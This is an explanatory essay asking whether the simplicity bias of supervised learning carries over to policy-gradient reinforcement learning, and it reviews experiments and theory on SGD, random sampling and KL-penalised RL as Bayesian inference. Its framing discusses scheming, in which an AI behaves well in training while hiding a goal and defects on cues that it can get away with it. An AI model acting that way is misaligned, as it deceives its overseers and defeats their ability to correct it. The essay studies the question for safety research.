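# Does the simplicity bias of supervised learning carry over to policy-gradient training?

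## The dispute and the two kinds of training

Neural networks that learn from labelled examples tend to end up computing simple functions, even when many complicated functions would fit the examples equally well. Machine-learning researchers use the term implicit bias (or inductive bias) for a training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that score the same, and simplicity bias for a tendency to favour functions of low complexity. Most of the evidence for a simplicity bias comes from supervised learning, in which a network adjusts its parameters to match a fixed set of inputs and correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the network, or policy, acts, receives a reward and changes so as to earn more. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, raise the probability of the policy's own actions in proportion to the reward that followed. One argument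 about the safety of advanced AI depends heavily on whether the simplicity bias carries over from supervised learning to policy-gradient training.

### The counting argument and its parody

That argument concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue a hidden goal later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model trained with today's usual methods on long and varied real-world tasks. Those methods are text prediction followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

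Part of his reasoning is a counting argument. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, meaning one run of a task from start to finish. To earn high reward, a non-schemer must value the coins or something very close to them, or want reward itself. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, since playing along in training keeps it in a position to pursue that goal afterwards. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward. The conclusion is that, other things equal, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters step by step on small batches of data, should produce a schemer.

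Carlsmith does not fully trust this inference because it treats every high-scoring model as equally likely to come out of training, and he sees no good reason to assume that. In a toy calculation, he supposes that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal and that each gradient step can cut the space of goals at least in half. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million. He finds a looser version of the argument, which he calls "hazy", more persuasive. Scheming can come about in lots of ways, so without a strong account of why training would avoid it, the possibility deserves real weight.

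Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. By its reasoning, SGD should find a network that overfits (matches the training examples and fails on new ones), because such networks can do almost anything on new inputs and so outnumber those that generalise, which must compute fairly specific functions. Their example is the addition of two four-digit numbers, which has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, hence 19,999^100,000,000 functions from problems to answers. Fixing the answers to 992 training problems still leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions. One picked uniformly at random would get an unseen problem right about once in 19,999 tries, yet real networks trained on those 992 problems generalise to the test problems.

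Networks generalize even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new data. Belrose and Pope point to experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new data, and they often lay close in parameter space to the good networks that ordinary SGD finds. Belrose and Pope trace the error in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

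The parody seriously weakens the strict counting argument. It weakens the hazy one less, because the claim that networks do not overfit does not imply that they will not scheme. That inference needs a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but some people who worry about scheming think that schemers are simple.

### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

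Several replies in the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay held that the parody counts the wrong things. Training does not pick functions off a list. It moves through parameter settings, and many settings compute the same function. Write θ for the parameters and f_θ for the function that they compute. If p(θ) is the distribution from which a programmer draws the starting parameters, each function f gets the prior probability

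P(f) = the total probability, under p(θ), of all settings θ with f_θ = f.

This function prior can be wildly uneven, and the counter-reply is that simple functions have far more settings behind them.

Computer programs show the same effect more clearly. Suppose programs are random strings of 100 bits, and a program that needs only k bits ignores the rest. Then 2^90 strings implement a rule that takes 10 bits to write, and 2^70 implement one that takes 30 bits, so a random string is about a million times likelier to implement the shorter rule. If we rerun the parody with programs, one that memorises the addition problems has to store 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or some 14,000 bits in all. It can answer the unseen problems in any way, but each extra bit needed to specify those answers halves a program's share and doubles the number of such programs, so the two effects cancel. All the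 memorising programs together have a weight of roughly 2^-14,000. A program that really adds needs far fewer bits, so the weighted count predicts generalisation.

It does not obviously rule out schemers, though. A schemer doesn't need to memorise its training behaviour, since it can work out what training rewards and do that. Its description has to include some long-term goal and whatever reasoning scheming requires, but there may be very many such goals. If 2^20 different long-term goals each took 20 bits more to describe than the intended goal, the two classes would have equal total weight. Which class has more weight depends on description lengths inside real networks, which nobody has measured.

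Both camps therefore need a claim about what training favours among solutions that score equally well. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who thinks scheming is the likely default, makes this point in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He argues that a schemer and an honestly aligned model behave identically in training, so only inductive biases can determine which one training produces, and he calls those biases "really confusing". He gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have scored just as well in training. His case for treating the function prior as the main influence rests on experiments, all in supervised learning, that compare SGD with random sampling of networks. The systems in dispute are also trained with reinforcement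 learning, which Belrose and Pope, in a footnote, treat as a close relative of inference and imitation.

### Two gradients

Both kinds of training climb a gradient, and on paper the two gradients look much alike. In supervised learning there is a dataset of N inputs x_i with correct answers y_i, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y on input x. Training moves the parameters along

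(1/N) Σ_i ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x_i).

Each term is the direction in parameter space that makes one correct answer more probable, and the sum averages these directions over the fixed dataset.

For the policy gradient, write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. An episode τ is a sequence of situations and actions, and its return R(τ) is the total reward. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, moves the parameters along an estimate of

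E_{τ ~ π_θ} [ Σ_t R(τ) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where the average runs over episodes that the policy itself generates. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of its online course Spinning Up, derives this in a few lines. The expected return is the sum over all episodes of P_θ(τ)R(τ). Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of that sum is the average of R(τ)∇_θ log P_θ(τ). The logarithm of an episode's probability splits into terms for the starting situation, for the environment's responses and for the policy's actions, and only the action terms depend on θ. The environment thus drops out of the formula, though it still determines which situations the average covers.

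Replacing the fixed answers in the supervised formula with sampled actions, and weighting each term by the return, gives the policy-gradient formula. Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in Reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, uses this to recast policy gradient as supervised learning in which discounted rewards (rewards that count for less the later they arrive) replace the true labels. The algebra is right, but four differences between the two kinds of training bear on whether we should expect the same implicit bias in both.

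In policy-gradient training, the learner generates its own data. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in a single situation, and one adjustable score sets the probability p of the right action. A supervised step on the label "right" pushes that score up with strength 1 − p. Under REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, the score changes only when the policy tries the right action, so the average push is p(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the two strengths are 0.9 and 0.09. At p = 0.001 they are 0.999 and about 0.001. Supervised learning therefore corrects a confident mistake quickly, while policy gradient barely changes it. The extra factor of p makes what the policy can learn next depend on which actions it already tends to try, and the supervised formula has no such factor.

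Supervised learning uses labels that give the correct answer, whereas policy-gradient training uses rewards that score only the answer the policy tried. Several quite different answers can receive the same reward, so an implicit bias has a wider set of equally good solutions to select from. The algorithm itself can also vary more. The OpenAI chapter shows that subtracting a baseline, which is any quantity that depends only on the situation, from the return leaves the average gradient unchanged. The subtraction does change the noise around that average. Two versions of policy gradient can therefore have the same average gradient at every point and still take different paths, so a bias found in one may not hold in the other.

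**The situations shift as the policy changes.** *Policy Gradients and Variance Reduction*, a set of lecture slides from Oakland University, contrasts the independent samples of supervised learning with the sequential, correlated data that a reinforcement learning agent generates, where its actions affect future states. An agent that learns to open a door starts to see the next room. This affects the statistical picture behind the function prior, in which SGD resembles a random draw from the functions that fit the data. That set of functions is fixed throughout a supervised run, but in policy-gradient training the data change at every step, and fitting any one batch means little. OpenAI's chapter warns that the "loss" on a batch can fall without limit while the policy's performance collapses. The nearest substitute for the set of functions that fit the data is the set of policies with high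 expected return. Each of these policies can behave in any way in the situations it never reaches, and those situations differ between policies.

When asked during his talk whether his argument assumed independent, identically distributed training data, Hubinger said that the situation "basically does not change" with online learning, in which a model's actions feed back into its training. He argued that sooner or later a model will be able to take a catastrophic action before anyone can correct it, and that everything up to that point counts as training. That may be so, but this point about deployment leaves open whether online learning changes the bias during training. Elsewhere in the talk he gave some reason to think it might, describing reinforcement learning as especially path dependent, with runs of the same set-up sometimes learning the task and sometimes learning almost nothing.

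**Policy-gradient training of large models starts from a pretrained network.** Carlsmith's 25% is for a model that has already learned to predict text, whereas the function prior above describes networks with random starting parameters. By the time policy gradient begins, the network has concepts, habits of speech and strong expectations about what comes next, so the relevant prior is the spread of behaviour in the pretrained model. Pretraining is training on a fixed dataset, so the supervised evidence may apply to it quite well. But the reinforcement-learning stage starts from a policy that gives some behaviours substantial probability and others almost none, and the p(1 − p) factor suggests that behaviours with probability near zero will be slow to appear, however much reward they would earn.

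### What "simple" has to mean

None of this can be tested until "simple" is defined, and writers on scheming define it in several ways. Carlsmith distinguishes three. The first, which he attributes to Hubinger, is the length of the program needed to write down the network's algorithm. That length depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that changing languages adds only a constant, but this doesn't help if the constant is as large as the difference under study. The second is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm, which ties simplicity to a resource that is limited during training. The third, which he calls trivial simplicity, counts a hypothesis as simple because it has high prior probability. On that definition, "training favours simple solutions" is true by construction and predicts nothing. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint about simplicity arguments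 for scheming.

Belrose and Pope use another notion of simplicity in their own evidence, saying that networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. Frequency and program length can disagree completely. For example, a one-line program can report whether a string of a hundred bits contains an odd number of ones, but changing any single bit flips the answer. This function is about as simple as possible by program length and about as complex as possible by frequency.

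Hubinger's version of the simplicity bias may favour schemers, but Belrose and Pope's counts against them. A schemer behaves well until it detects a subtle cue that it could get away with something else, so its behaviour must change sharply on a small change of input, which Belrose and Pope's version penalises. Hubinger measures the length of the algorithm as the weights encode it. By his account, a schemer can work out afresh each time what behaviour training favours, which takes more computation when the model runs but need not take a longer description in the weights.

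The size of a simplicity bias matters as well as its direction. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, any of which could serve as its goal. Pointing to one of them takes about 50 bits on average, so choosing the simplest goal would save only around 50 parameters in a network of a trillion, which gives the bias very little to act on.

Researchers studying policies must also choose between the complexity of the goal they ascribe to a policy and the complexity of its behaviour across situations. In most experiments, they can directly measure only the complexity of behaviour, and they still have to decide which situations to include.

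Two policies can earn the same return even though one is simpler by a measure fixed in advance. The question for the cases is whether policy-gradient training, on data that the policy generates itself, arrives at the simpler policy about as reliably as SGD does on a fixed dataset, and whether this depends on starting from random or pretrained parameters.

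## Supervised evidence: SGD compared with random sampling of networks

Comparing SGD with random sampling directly tests where SGD's bias towards simple functions comes from in supervised learning. Both methods produce many networks that share one architecture and fit the same training set perfectly. SGD does this by training from many random starting points, while random sampling repeatedly draws the parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit. If both methods produce the same functions about equally often, SGD's bias comes mostly from the architecture, because random sampling adds no bias of its own.

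### A posterior over functions

Let P(f) be the function prior, as before, and S a training set. Discarding every function that gets a training label wrong, and rescaling the rest so that their probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the probability that a random network gets every training label right, which is the sum of P(f) over all the functions that fit. The B stands for Bayesian, since this is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for anything else. Because P(S) is the same for every f, conditioning on the training data rules out the functions that don't fit but doesn't change the relative odds of those that do.

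P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, run from a random starting point, ends at f. It may differ from P_B, which measures how much of parameter space computes f. A function that occupies only a tiny region could still be reached from many starting points if gradients point towards that region from far away.

### Why random networks should compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that P(f) falls exponentially as f becomes more complex. They started from a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a broad class of input-output maps:

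P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces f. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f, so each extra unit of complexity divides the upper bound by 2^a. As with the random programs in the previous section, the intuition is that short rules leave more bits free to vary.

The bound requires the map from parameters to functions to have a short description compared with the functions it produces, to be nonlinear, and to have many more parameter settings than functions. The number of functions must also be large. Finally, the map must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, which score as complex on any practical measure although a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet the other conditions and concede that this last one is the least understood.

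Even when the bound applies, it doesn't show that a simplicity bias exists, because a map that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy it. Evidence for the bias has to come from experiment. The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare without guaranteeing that simple ones are common. Even if a schemer's algorithm has a short description, the bound therefore doesn't show that random networks often implement it.

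The three researchers used a network small enough that randomly drawn parameters would produce some functions repeatedly. It had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. The researchers drew parameters up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared.

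The frequencies followed a simple law in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r·ln 2^128), so the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, no function would have turned up twice. The researchers estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10^10 can show only about ten of those, so the rest is extrapolation, though the law fitted well over the visible range with no adjustable parameters.

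All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The main measure was Lempel-Ziv complexity, the number of distinct chunks a compression algorithm needs to reproduce the string of a function's 128 outputs. Probability was also related to the length of the function's shortest Boolean expression and to two measures of how easily a change of input flips the output. The measures were correlated but not identical, so these results do not show which kind of simplicity the prior favours when a function is simple in program length but not in sensitivity, or the reverse. The bias also has a drawback, since the same network generalised badly when trained on a complex target function.

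Valle Pérez and colleagues then compared the posterior with the results of training. They picked a target function, trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs, and averaged over many training sets. Plain SGD failed to reach zero error, so they used Adam (a variant of SGD that adapts its step size for each parameter) and a version of SGD that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong. Both optimizers found individual functions about as often as the posterior predicted. But the posterior depends on how widely the random weights are spread, and the agreement was significantly worse when they drew the weights from a narrower distribution. In an appendix, they report that weights varied far less after SGD training than under their chosen prior, and acknowledge that SGD may add its own bias towards better solutions.

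Their evidence on larger networks is indirect. If SGD picks fitting functions with the posterior's probabilities, a theorem from learning theory limits its expected error on new inputs:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

where m is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the limit fails. A training set that random networks often label correctly thus comes with a low limit. On 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network (the usual design for images) had an error of 2.3% against a limit of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the figures were 32.0% and 48.5%. The limits are loose, but they rank the datasets correctly and rise as the researchers replace true labels with random ones. Working backwards from the 13.4%, a random network labels all 10,000 digits correctly with a probability of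 very roughly 2^-2,000. Coin flips would manage it with probability 2^-10,000. So the prior leans enormously towards the right answer, and yet nobody could ever draw a random network that fits.

### A million runs of SGD

Two years later, Louis's group tested the comparison much more thoroughly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) examines the probability of each individual function, which reveals far more than average accuracy.

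To make functions countable, they defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, and kept only networks with no training errors. All tasks had two classes. With 100 test images there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions that fit the training set. These were the set-ups:

| Data | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 |
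| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing in two groups | The same, and convolutional networks with and without extra layers | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, a network that reads a sequence word by word | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere, radar measurements | Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 |

For each set-up they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from fresh random parameters, stopped each at the first pass through the data with 100% training accuracy, and recorded its labels on the test set. They estimated P_SGD for a given labelling, or its counterpart for another optimiser, as the share of runs that ended in that labelling.

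The posterior was harder to get because random sampling would almost never produce a network that fits 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues instead used the fact that, as the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution (a Gaussian process), whose covariances can be computed from the architecture. With squared-error loss, which penalizes the squared distance from the correct value, they could condition this distribution on the training labels exactly and draw as many samples as they liked. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied all the probabilities in an experiment by one constant, which was 3.59 for the digits but about 115,000 for the film reviews. The cross-entropy results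 are therefore much more informative about the relative probabilities of functions than about their absolute probabilities.

The cleanest result comes from the fully connected network trained on the digits with squared-error loss and plain SGD. In samples of a million trained networks and a million draws from the posterior, 913 functions appeared in both. They carried 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The two probabilities of an individual function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average probability over all 10^30 functions is about 10^-30. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each case. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior draws misclassified 1.61%.

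Mingard and colleagues also estimated the posterior for functions too rare to appear in a sample, by flipping test labels at random and computing the probability of the resulting labelling. More than half of all labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. The posterior still puts most of its weight on those few labellings, because a labelling's probability falls roughly exponentially with its number of errors. Probability also falls with complexity, measured by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input with a different label. This ratio measures how abruptly behaviour changes, so it is much closer to Belrose and Pope's notion of simplicity than to Hubinger's program length.

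Strong correlations also appeared for convolutional networks, for the film reviews, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. Changes to the architecture shifted both distributions together. For example, max-pooling, which summarises neighbouring image features and usually helps with images, made the lowest-error function more probable under both the posterior and Adam.

According to the paper's appendix, errors on different test images are almost independent under both methods, and a few hard images account for most of them. The probability of any labelling is therefore close to a product of 100 single-image probabilities. The same images are hard for SGD and the posterior, and the match across 913 functions largely follows from this. The agreement is still real, but it is a little less surprising and provides fewer than 913 separate confirmations.

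### Where the match weakens

The posterior does not depend on the optimiser, so any difference between optimisers comes from training. Mingard and colleagues found several. On the digits, with batches of 128 examples and cross-entropy loss, average error ranged from 1.02% for RMSprop to 2.63% for Adagrad. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at 512 reduced it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, the effect of batch size was reversed. They call these effects second-order, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. But a factor of two and a half in the error rate is large if the question is which of two comparably probable solutions training produces.

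They made one check without the Gaussian approximation, on the seven-input network. They drew ten billion networks at random and kept those that fitted 32 training inputs, which gave samples from the true posterior. SGD's probabilities were similar in size to those from random sampling throughout, but with cross-entropy loss SGD gave the most likely functions about twice as much probability. The check was possible only for target functions that random networks produce fairly often, so it covers only cases where the prior already favours the target.

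The larger failures occurred in other set-ups. The table shows, for four experiments with squared-error loss, how much of each method's probability fell on functions that both methods found.

| Experiment in Mingard and colleagues | Share of posterior | Share of optimiser's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct labels, SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised, SGD | 99.3% | 24.3% |
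| Film reviews, Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% |

The film-review figures come from only 2,200 trained networks, so chance accounts for some of the gap. On the ionosphere data, Adam found a narrower set of functions than posterior sampling did. The most telling case is randomised labels, where SGD still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but three quarters of its runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. Its error was 13.4%, against 5.80% for random sampling. Similarly, with 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, only about 40% of Adagrad's runs ended in functions that appeared in the posterior sample.

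Mingard and colleagues explain both cases with the same argument. If the region of parameter space that computes one function is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, almost any reasonable search will find the larger region first. When the labels are few or partly random, the functions that fit them have more similar volumes, so the details of the search determine which one it finds. They compare this with evolution, where RNA molecules in nature tend to have the shapes that many different sequences produce, because mutation reaches those shapes first. The argument is informal, but their data bear out its prediction. It also gives a reason for caution about rewards, because a reward that is very noisy or leaves many quite different policies tied could put training in the regime where the match broke down.

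Some networks may lack the bias. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Greg Yang and Hadi Salman, which found that the bias towards simple functions fades with depth in networks with the smooth activation functions tanh and erf, once the random weights are large enough. This does not happen with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise, and which Mingard and colleagues used in their experiments.

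They chose wide layers so that the Gaussian approximation would be accurate, and they did not vary the width. Their results therefore leave open the effect of width, which later researchers disagree about most.

### Finding networks by guessing

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests whether SGD matters by fitting networks without it. It uses "guess-and-check", which draws random parameter vectors until one classifies the training set perfectly, and Pattern Search, which tries out changes to the parameters without computing gradients. On training sets small enough for these methods to be practical, their test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the implicit regularisation usually credited to SGD depends little on the choice of optimiser.

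The conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) include guess-and-check tests on 16 digits in two classes, and gradient-free searches on 100 to 1,000 images in ten classes. Guessing cannot scale much further because a random network is so unlikely to fit thousands of labels. The method therefore tests the role of SGD without a Gaussian approximation, but only on problems far smaller than those Mingard and colleagues studied.

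*Neural Redshift* (2024) reproduces the guess-and-check result with a different loss function, but not when an "unbiased learner" replaces the ordinary network as a control. This suggests that random search generalises because of how the architecture maps parameters to functions, which agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison for networks of different sizes and got a different result. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the 2023 experiments and found guess-and-check inferior to gradient descent, especially for wide networks. Extra width improved only the networks that gradient descent found, whereas Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guessing.

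Alexander and colleagues set out to resolve the conflict by proof, using a model simple enough to analyse. The task is to reconstruct a large low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents its guess as a product of several matrices, which is a neural network with no nonlinear units or only simple ones. They proved that as the layers get wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one random setting of the weights and ignoring the measurements. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent from small starting weights does well on such problems, so theirs is, to their knowledge, the first proof that random sampling can be worse than gradient descent. They also proved that with purely linear layers and suitably normalised weights, guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation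 as depth increases.

In the linear case, each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so as width grows the entries behave more and more like independent Gaussian numbers. In the infinite-width limit, measuring some entries gives no information about the others, and the prior no longer favours low rank. The preference reappears under gradient descent because training from small weights builds up the matrix gradually, a few patterns at a time. Mingard and colleagues relied on the same limit and found that it generalised well. The results are compatible because an infinitely wide ReLU network still gives similar images similar labels, which is most of what digit classification needs. Whether the architecture alone supplies the right bias thus depends on the kind of simplicity the task requires.

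The most recent theory is more favourable to random sampling. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks uniformly at random among all the weights, within fixed limits, that fit the data. They suppose that some small ReLU network, w units wide and d layers deep, already computes the target function to a close approximation. A network of width W and depth D can contain that small network in a huge number of ways, and its weights can wobble a little without spoiling the result. So the large networks that copy the small one fill a volume that dwarfs that of the badly generalising fits. With n training examples the error is at most on the order of

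w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Take a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and a task that a network 10 wide and 2 deep could do. The numerator is then 200,000, while the large network has about ten million parameters.

If m of the labels are corrupted, a similar limit holds with an extra term that grows with m. Most earlier proofs needed weights from a discrete set and labels without errors, and Madhow and Wang remove both restrictions. But their limit grows with W and becomes useless when the network is very wide and there is little data, which is where Alexander and colleagues found that guessing fails. The limit also applies only to an ideal random learner, and Madhow and Wang don't claim that SGD resembles one.

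Mingard and colleagues followed their earlier study with a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications* on an inbuilt Occam's razor in neural networks. Madhow and Wang group the two as analyses of SGD from the viewpoint of Bayesian sampling. The supervised evidence gives fairly good support to the moderate claim that, in standard networks on structured data, the function prior is strongly biased towards simple functions and this bias accounts for most of the difference between good and bad generalisation. The stronger claim that the optimiser hardly matters is false for wide matrix products and disputed for wide networks in general.

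### The conditions behind the match

In all these experiments, the training set S stayed fixed while the network learned. The posterior requires this because P(S) is a single number only if S does not change. A policy that generates its own data has no single S.

Mingard and colleagues also discarded the training runs that did not reach zero error, so their P_SGD is a distribution over only the successful runs. Few reinforcement-learning problems have a checkable equivalent of zero error, so a posterior over policy parameters needs a weight that rises gradually with return instead of an all-or-nothing likelihood.

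Every run began at random parameters drawn from almost the same distribution that defined the prior, which makes it plausible that the volume of a region predicts how often training ends there. But pretrained parameters lie in one small neighbourhood that training on text selected. The volume a function fills across all of parameter space may have little to do with how easily training reaches it from that neighbourhood.

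The last condition is how a function was defined. Except on the seven-input network, a function was a list of labels on 50 or 100 test inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. Larger test sets were impractical because doubling the size roughly squares the number of samples needed. Two networks that agree on the test inputs count as the same function, however much they differ elsewhere. So a network that behaves well on all 100 inputs but differently on some rare cue counts as the same function as one that behaves well everywhere, and the dispute about scheming concerns the relative weight of these two kinds of network.

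## The argument that reinforcement learning is Bayesian inference

The posterior in the supervised experiments needs a fixed training set, which policy-gradient training doesn't have. Belrose and Pope nevertheless hold that gradient descent shapes virtually all AIs, including those trained by reinforcement learning, to mimic some distribution of training data. They defend the claim about reinforcement learning in a footnote to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They say that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy is Bayesian inference, where the reference policy is the prior and the reward is evidence about what to do. If the objective instead has an entropy bonus for acting randomly, they say it is Bayesian inference with a uniform prior over actions. They describe REINFORCE without either term as "generalized" imitation, in which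 the learner negatively imitates episodes that earned less than expected.

The claim about KL penalties has a short, correct proof. But the simplicity results carry over only if the posterior in that proof is the kind that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD.

### How a penalised reward becomes a posterior

Take a single situation, such as one prompt to a language model, and let x stand for a possible output. The reference policy gives it probability π0(x), and the policy in training gives it π(x). The KL divergence

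KL(π, π0) = Σ_x π(x) log [π(x) / π0(x)]

is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours outputs that are rare under π0. Training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = E_{x ~ π}[r(x)] − β KL(π, π0),

where r(x) is the reward and β sets the price of departing from π0. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best possible policy is

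π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of π(x)/π*(x), which is log[π(x)/π0(x)] − r(x)/β + log Z. Averaging over outputs drawn from π and multiplying by β gives, after rearrangement,

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the only optimum, and increasing J is the same as reducing the KL divergence between π and π*.

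The Bayesian reading starts with a yes/no variable for whether an action is optimal. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them keeps this probability at or below 1. With π0 as the prior, conditioning on "yes" gives exactly π* as the posterior. Variational inference approximates a posterior by the closest member of some family of distributions, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is a case of it.

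Suppose a model answers a prompt in English prose with probability 0.90, in English verse with probability 0.09 and in French with probability 0.01. French earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β = 0.25, the French answer's weight is multiplied by exp(1/0.25), or about 55, and rises from 0.01 to 0.55. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.59 for prose, 0.06 for verse and 0.36 for French. This policy has a J of about 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the unchanged model and −0.15 for a policy that always answers in French, because its penalty outweighs its reward. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and French gets over 99% of the probability. Prose stays ten times as likely as verse in both cases, just as conditioning on training data leaves the relative odds of the fitting functions unchanged.

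### What is Bayesian about it

In a coin-tossing experiment, the model of the coin fixes how strongly each toss counts as evidence, whereas here the programmer sets the strength of the "evidence" by choosing β. Halving β squares the factor by which reward multiplies the odds, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly describes the probabilistic inference in this framework as "computation, not statistical inference". The division between prior and evidence is also partly a matter of convention, since Levine notes that any uneven prior over actions can be moved into the reward. In the example, a uniform prior combined with the reward r(x) + β log π0(x) gives the same π*.

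An entropy bonus fits the same algebra, because the entropy of a policy equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. With a uniform prior over the three answers and β = 0.25, French gets about 96%. But a uniform prior over actions contains no preference for simplicity. Across a hundred new situations with two possible actions in each, a prior that is uniform in every situation gives all 2^100 patterns of behaviour the same probability. Rewards earned elsewhere therefore carry no information about the new situations, and the posterior gives each action there a probability of one half. This is the same uniform distribution over functions as in Belrose and Pope's parody. If a policy trained with an entropy bonus does better than chance in new situations, the cause must be the network, which the formula does not include.

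The usual entropy bonus also departs slightly from the theory when a task has several steps. Levine explains that the bonus encourages the policy to act randomly in the situations it visits, while the inference objective also rewards it for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. To make the two match, a programmer has to subtract the log-probability of each action from the reward.

Environments that respond at random are a larger complication. Suppose that a safe action always returns −5, while a gamble returns 0 once in a hundred tries and −100 otherwise. Exact inference weights each action by the average of the exponential of its return, which is about 0.0067 for the safe action and 0.01 for the gamble. It therefore prefers the gamble, even though the gamble's average return is −99. This happens because conditioning on success also conditions on good luck. Levine corrects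 the error by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary, which makes the result an approximation to the posterior. The problem does not arise for a model that answers one prompt, but it matters for AI agents that use tools or browse the web. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the equivalence for such agents, over whole trajectories.

### Outputs and functions

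These complications would matter little if the posterior were over functions, but it is over outputs. The resemblance to the supervised case is closest with rewards of 0 and 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the base model conditioned on being correct. In that limit, the probability of each correct output is its base-model probability divided by the total base-model probability of all correct outputs, and wrong outputs get zero. The supervised posterior P(f)/P(S) has the same form, but it is a distribution over functions.

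| | Posterior in the supervised experiments | Posterior in KL-penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Has a probability | A whole function | One output in one situation |
| Prior | Share of random parameter settings that compute the function | Reference policy's probability of the output |
| Evidence | A fixed set of correct labels | The exponential of reward divided by β |
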